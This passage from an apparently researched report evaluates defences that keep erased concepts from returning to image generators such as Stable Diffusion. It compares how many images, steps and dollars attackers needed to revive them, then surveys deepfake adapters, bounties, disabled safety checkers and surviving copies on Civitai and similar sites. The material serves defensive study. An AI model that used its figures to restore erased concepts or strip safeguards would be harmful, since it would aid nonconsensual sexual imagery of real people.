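The method mathematically guarantees that hardening doesn't change a layer's output for inputs along the protected directions, so the harmless concepts should survive. The paper also claims that hardening ensures later fine-tuning "cannot undo the achieved erasure", but this doesn't follow. The projection applies to the developer's own updates during those 100 steps, and anyone else can fine-tune the released weights without it.

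Suppose a layer has two weights, (2, 3), and the harmless concepts use only the first. The erasure gradient is (4, 5). Projection reduces it to (0, 5), and a step of size 0.1 changes the weights to (2, 2.5) without changing the output for the harmless concepts. An attacker whose gradient is (−4, −5) then takes a step of the same size without projection and gets (2.4, 3). This returns the second weight, the only one that hardening changed, to its original value.

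Hardening can still help against some training. In a simple layer like this one, the gradient can only point along the inputs that the training pictures produce. Pictures of eggs and pearls produce inputs that use only the first weight, so fine-tuning on them doesn't change the second. Pictures of golf balls would probably produce inputs that use both. There is therefore some reason to expect protection against harmless pictures that resemble the chosen concepts, but much less against pictures of the erased concept.

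Aladawi and colleagues tested only the harmless case, with the sequence of ten related concepts and 500 pictures described earlier. The table compares their method with Meta-Unlearning, both applied to Stable Diffusion 1.4 after ESD-u. The revival rows give the number of pictures used before the concept passed the earlier double threshold, which includes recognition in at least 30% of pictures.

| Measure | ESD-u alone | With projection | With Meta-Unlearning |
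|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh: pictures before revival | 300 | none after 500 | about 350 |
| Van Gogh: peak recognition | 71.4% | 28.6% | 35.2% |
| Golf ball: pictures before revival | 50 | about 200 | none after 500 |
| Golf ball: peak recognition | 75.0% | 40.0% | 22.5% |
| Developer's time | none | about 6 minutes | about 2 hours |
| Developer's GPU memory | none | about 12 GB | over 40 GB |

(The only GPU the paper lists for its experiments has 40 gigabytes, so it's unclear how the last figure was obtained.)

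Projection kept Van Gogh's style from reviving by this definition, but the 28.6% success rate is only just below the threshold. At that rate, nine tries give a 95% chance of at least one success, compared with three tries without the defence. At five seconds per try, the defence adds half a minute.

The results also depend on the developer's choices. One setting controls how much of the variation the protected directions cover. When this setting was too low or too high, Van Gogh's style returned after about 400 pictures. For golf balls, choosing other sports balls instead of things that look like golf balls halved the delay.

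Projection didn't delay the return of the golf ball at any setting when the erasure method was ESD-x. Aladawi and colleagues suggest that after ESD-x, fine-tuning has to restore only the link between word and picture, which takes too little training for projection to block. Projection also didn't fix UCE's failure to erase the golf ball, and it slightly raised the peak for Receler, from 20 to 25%. The method needs little computing, but its effect on ordinary pictures is less clear because the main paper gives no overall score for image quality.

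### How hard the attackers tried

Immunization is supposed to resist people who want the erased content, so the most relevant tests train the model on pictures of that content. For each defence, the table gives the longest such test and a rough estimate of how long it would take at Liu and Zhang's DreamBooth speed.

| Defence | Longest deliberate restoration attempt | Approximate time on a home card |
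|---|---|---|
| IMMA | 20 passes through 20 pictures | 3 minutes |
| Meta-Unlearning | 300 steps | 2.5 minutes |
| GIFT | 2,500 steps on 20 pictures | 20 minutes |
| Patronus | 500 steps with 2,000 pictures, where it began to fail | 4 minutes or more |
| Gradient projection | none | none |

These estimates assume one picture per step. If the attack on Patronus used 30 pictures per step, the largest number in its simulated attacks, it would take about two hours. At the illustrative rental price of one dollar an hour, it would cost about $2, and the GIFT attack would cost about 33 cents.

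None of these tests shows that a defence can withstand all the resources a hobbyist could use. Attacks within a hobbyist's means at least partly defeated Meta-Unlearning and Patronus. IMMA and GIFT held in some of their tests, but those tests used 20 pictures and a few minutes of training, so it is unknown whether the defences would hold against 200 pictures and an evening of training. Collecting 2,000 pictures, as for Patronus, is tedious, but one person could do it for most subjects.

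The attackers in these tests also adapted little to the defences. Zheng and Yeh showed sample pictures from a few cases where the attacker's method differed from the simulated one. Abdalla and colleagues switched to LoRA once, and Gao and colleagues kept one learning rate throughout. Patronus's developers tested it against the widest range of training methods, but attacked only one protected part at a time. A real attacker who knows how a defence works can choose pictures and training methods accordingly, and can try again from the same downloaded weights after a failed run.

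Yuan and colleagues' tests of their substitute-style erasure method have a similar gap. The method resisted their attack, but the attack used only other styles, so the result doesn't show whether using a few real Van Gogh paintings would restore his style.

Most of the measured results come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, so they don't show whether the defences would work better or worse in a model like Flux. Outside tests have also been less favourable than the original papers. Abdalla and colleagues found that IMMA did more damage than its developers had found. Aladawi and colleagues found that Meta-Unlearning delayed the return of Van Gogh's style by only about 50 pictures, in a test where nobody was trying to restore it.

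The case for these methods is stronger when restoration is accidental. Gao and colleagues found that after 300 steps of fine-tuning on pictures of dogs, desks and trees, models with their defence produced nudity in 3 to 8% of pictures, compared with 6 to 27% for models without it. A company that fine-tunes models for customers could benefit from that difference, since its customers aren't trying to defeat the safeguard. For a developer, six minutes of hardening or two hours of meta-unlearning adds little to the time needed to train the model.

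## What model-sharing sites show about cost in practice

On sites where people share image models, many users train nothing and spend only the time it takes to download an adapter that somebody else made. A laboratory experiment measures what one person spends on retraining a model once, so it can't show how many other people then use the result.

### One training run, hundreds of downloads

The main site of this kind is Civitai, which opened in November 2022 and specialises in image generation. Wagner and Cetinic (*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, 2025) collected the records of 231,252 models that users had published there by the end of 2024. More than 90% were adapters.

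In *Deepfakes on Demand*, a study of models made to imitate real people, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted 34,439 models on Civitai that the uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". People had downloaded them about 14.9 million times, and four-fifths were also tagged as LoRA adapters. The count seems sound, because Wagner and Cetinic, using a different marker in the site's records, classed about 15% of all adapters, or roughly 33,000, as imitations of real people.

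Each model was downloaded 433 times on average. If each took 15 minutes to train, that is about two seconds of training per download. Downloads were uneven, with the 100 most popular models accounting for about a tenth of them. The number of downloads is also not the number of users, since one person can download hundreds of models and never open most of them.

The skill was shared even more widely than the computing. These models all came from only 2,804 accounts. Half of them had uploaded just one model, and one account had uploaded 975.

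Hawkins and colleagues read the names and descriptions of 15,349 Stable Diffusion and Flux variants on Civitai and Hugging Face, leaving out those with very few downloads. They judged that 2,083 were meant to depict identifiable people, including 29% of the Flux variants and 7% of the Stable Diffusion variants. Of those 2,083, 96% depicted women. By December 2024, four months after Flux came out, 44% of the new Flux adapters on Civitai imitated a real person.

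### Where the figures for training come from

Hawkins and colleagues report that someone can make such an adapter with as few as 20 pictures, 24 gigabytes of graphics memory and about 15 minutes of training. They took the number of pictures from uploaders' notes and a guide on Civitai, and the time and memory from online tutorials, rather than training any adapters themselves. These are minimums, and some of the most popular models used around 200 pictures.

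The time is believable, since Polowczyk and colleagues' restoration adapter also took about 15 minutes on a home graphics card. The paper describes the equipment as a consumer-grade laptop, but the memory figure of 24 gigabytes matches an RTX 4090. A tutorial that trains a Flux adapter in that much memory presumably compresses the model's weights first.

Records from a sharing site also omit failed attempts, since people upload the adapters that worked. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues generated no pictures, so they can't say how good the likenesses were or how often people used the models for sexual images. About 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", but fewer than 1% had "nude" or "nsfw". Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid the more explicit tags. The count of models also excludes any that their makers kept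 private.

### Paying or asking somebody else

Someone who can't find the right adapter on Civitai can post a "bounty", a paid request that other users compete to fulfil. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) covers 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025. About three-fifths were for a LoRA adapter, and most of the rest were for finished pictures. The average payment was $6.00 for adult requests and $5.30 for others.

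At the illustrative rental price of a dollar an hour, 15 minutes of computing costs 25 cents, so most of a $5 or $6 payment would be for somebody's time and skill. But the averages cover every type of bounty, and Ghosh and colleagues call them lower bounds because some buyers arranged further payments in the comments. The averages also leave out the work of entrants who didn't win.

Many makers seem to work for very little. All the "Celebrity" models on Civitai had together earned about $1,500 in tips, or roughly 4 cents per model. Others run a business elsewhere. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) traced shared links and accounts across eight model-sharing sites and found one group of 668 related models whose makers advertised a price list and 914 completed commissions.

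Users don't necessarily need their own graphics card either, because some commercial services run models for customers. On two such services, Wang and colleagues found 3,930 entries for models from their survey, nearly all of them on one service.

Some people ask others to make sexual fakes instead of using a model themselves. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, followed an anonymous forum for 41 days in early 2026 and identified 24,105 sexual fakes of real people. A small group of users fulfilled requests from those who lacked the skill to make their own. About 56% of the fakes showed people who weren't celebrities, according to an automatic classifier that was right 88% of the time in a test.

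That share is much larger than on the model-sharing sites, and Cui and colleagues cite a drop in the effort required as one reason. An adapter for a particular face requires a collection of photographs, which is easiest to get for a celebrity. Newer tools that edit or animate an existing picture need only one photograph and no training for each new person.

### Adaptation is not restoration

Most of these adapters teach a model a face, a character or a style that it couldn't draw well before. Their makers usually weren't undoing an erasure, because concepts had rarely been erased from the base models. So although the counts show that adaptation is cheap and common, they aren't evidence that hobbyists have restored erased concepts.

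A test by Wang and colleagues supports this reading. They surveyed 23,947 models, nearly all of them adapters, that advertised something at least one major site prohibits or restricts. Three-quarters involved sex or nudity, more than a third involved copyrighted characters and similar material, and many fell into both groups. The researchers tried 170 of these models on prompts that matched what each one advertised, and an automatic judge rated the pictures' harmfulness from 1 to 5. The specialised models scored 3.42, or 3.49 with the trigger words their makers recommended, but the ordinary base models already produced much of the same material and scored 3.07.

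Widely used open models that came with concept erasure are hard to find. *Video Deepfake Abuse* examined the documentation of ten popular open video generators and found no mention of unlearning, a broader term that includes concept erasure, or of protection against retraining. The paper didn't check image generators in the same way, and a developer can use a method without documenting it. Among image generators, the clearest candidate is FLUX.2, which Black Forest Labs fine-tuned to suppress certain concepts before release. Hawkins and colleagues' figures end in 2024, before FLUX.2 came out, so their data on Flux adapters can't show how well its suppression has lasted.

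Only 45 of the 1,141 full models in the survey by Wang and colleagues included the safety checker, and the descriptions of eight of those included instructions for disabling it. Some makers of the other models may never have had the checker to remove. Either way, someone who downloads one of these models will rarely get a filter with it.

### What users did about filtered training data

Users of Stable Diffusion 2.x could have fine-tuned sexual content back into it, as its developer had pointed out. *Video Deepfake Abuse* counted the models on Civitai that users had built on each generation of Stable Diffusion and tagged as sexual.

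| Base model | Sexual pictures in the training data | Models tagged sexual | Sexual models per 100 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | largely unfiltered | 37,075 | 49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | filtered | 186 | 20 |
| SDXL | not disclosed | 19,015 | 69 |

Version 1.x has about 200 times as many sexual models as version 2.x, mostly because version 2.x is unpopular in general. The ratios imply that people built about 80 times as many non-sexual models on version 1.x as on version 2.x. The remaining factor of about 2.5 comes from the smaller proportion of sexual models among those built on version 2.x.

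The filter may also have contributed to the model's unpopularity. *Video Deepfake Abuse* quotes forum users who said that people had abandoned the model because it couldn't produce sexual content, but others complained that it was poor at celebrities and artists' styles. Few people retrained it. They could keep using version 1.x at no cost and later move to SDXL.

People may still do a lot of retraining on a filtered model if they want it for other reasons. Alibaba reported filtering the training data of its open video generator, Wan, for inappropriate content, but gave almost no details. Wan still accounted for 62% of the search results for sexual video models on Civitai and an archive of Civitai's models, and Cui and colleagues attributed two-thirds of the forum's videos to it. The filter may have missed a lot, or users may have thought such a capable model was worth retraining.

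The cost of a large retraining project can also be spread over many later users. More than half of the models in Wang and colleagues' survey were built on two families that hobbyists and small developers had derived from SDXL. Anyone who makes an adapter for one of these families benefits from the earlier training and pays only for the adapter. SDXL's developer didn't disclose how it had filtered the data, so it's unclear whether these families restored what a filter had removed.

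These surveys count retrained models without measuring the pictures or computing time that went into them, so they can't show how much more of either a community retraining takes than a single adapter. The closest measurement is still Creţu and colleagues' laboratory test, in which 1,000 pictures and 16 minutes were enough to undo most of a filter's effect. A project that aims to improve a whole category of pictures for thousands of users would presumably use far more. However, at least 211 of the full models in Wang and colleagues' survey took almost no resources to make, because they were produced by merging the weights of existing models without any training.

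### Use that the sites don't record

People who make illegal material have good reason not to publish their models. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on Civitai designed for photorealistic pictures of children. The site had reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse imagery and removing about five to ten such models a month.

Child-safety organisations see some of what happens in private. Kale and colleagues, citing work by Thorn, report that offenders fine-tune open models on their own computers using software with a graphical interface. This confirms that offenders retrain models locally, but it doesn't show how common this is, how long it takes or how many fail.

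Hotline report totals can't fill that gap. According to Kale and colleagues, the US clearinghouse for such reports received more than 440,000 about AI-generated material in the first half of 2025, but that total doesn't separate locally altered models from online services or ordinary editing tools. The trend is also uncertain, because Kale and colleagues give 7,000 reports for 2023 and 2024, while *Video Deepfake Abuse* gives 67,000 for 2024 alone, using a definition that also covers things like grooming guides.

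### Removals and the copies that survive them

A host can stop offering a model for download, but it can't remove copies people have already downloaded. Civitai started by restricting commissions, banning bounties for depictions of real people in August 2024. Ghosh and colleagues found that such requests continued.

Civitai took stronger measures when companies that process card payments put pressure on it. In April 2025, it banned several kinds of extreme content and made models of real people harder to find and earn money from, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It still lost card payments in May (404 Media, *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*). That month it also banned models of real people altogether, and 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* says the site partly cited new laws in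 the United States and Europe. Tensor.Art, a competitor, restricted pornographic and celebrity models in July and called the step temporary. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* also attributes this change to payment companies.

Users had begun copying the models before the ban took effect. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, and a reporter found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The true number could be much higher, since the reporter could count only the copies the search turned up. *Video Deepfake Abuse* adds that some stayed on Hugging Face for nearly five months despite requests to remove them.

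Wang and colleagues saw a similar reaction to the April rules. A day after Civitai announced them, a large batch of its models appeared on an archive that publishes no content policy. Uploads to Civitai of the kinds of model they studied hardly changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May. By May 2026, 997 of the 8,318 models they found through the archive were gone from Civitai but still available.

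Most links on the forum that Cui and colleagues followed led to one archive. Of the sexual models shared through it, 63% had been deleted from their original host at least once. The researchers collected only links that still worked, so their data excludes models that had vanished completely and can't show what share of deleted models survive. The same limitation applies to the 997 models.

No study here directly compares the number of available models before and after the May ban. Wang and colleagues found 935 models of real people across eight sites in 2026, while Civitai alone had 34,439 at the end of 2024, but these counts aren't directly comparable. Wang and colleagues searched for words such as those in the sites' policies, and most models of real people are named after the person, so their search would have missed many of them in 2024 too.

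The best controlled evidence is about images, not models. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied what happened in 2025 when the United States passed a law against sharing sexual deepfakes and a major deepfake site closed. They compared the deepfake sections of three other forums with sections for other pornography. Sharing and requests both increased in the deepfake sections. Some of the closed site's users may have moved there, so the total may not have risen, but the result does show that demand continued after the site closed.

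*Video Deepfake Abuse* argues that removals are still worthwhile because many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little skill, who may give up if a model takes effort to find. Its evidence comes from digital piracy, where one study found that removing links from search results increased legal sales by 11 to 14%. The comparison is imperfect because a film pirate can buy the film legally, while someone seeking fake nudes of a classmate has no legal alternative. Even so, removals make the process harder for beginners, who have to learn to train an adapter or pay somebody else if they can't find one to download.

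Hosts could make removals last longer by sharing the digital fingerprints of deleted files, as Wang and colleagues recommend. A site could then recognise an exact copy under any name, although a small change to the file would alter an ordinary fingerprint. Hawkins and colleagues suggest acting against uploaders as well as files. Because so few accounts are responsible for so many models, banning the busiest accounts could reduce the supply of new adapters, but it wouldn't affect the copies people already have.
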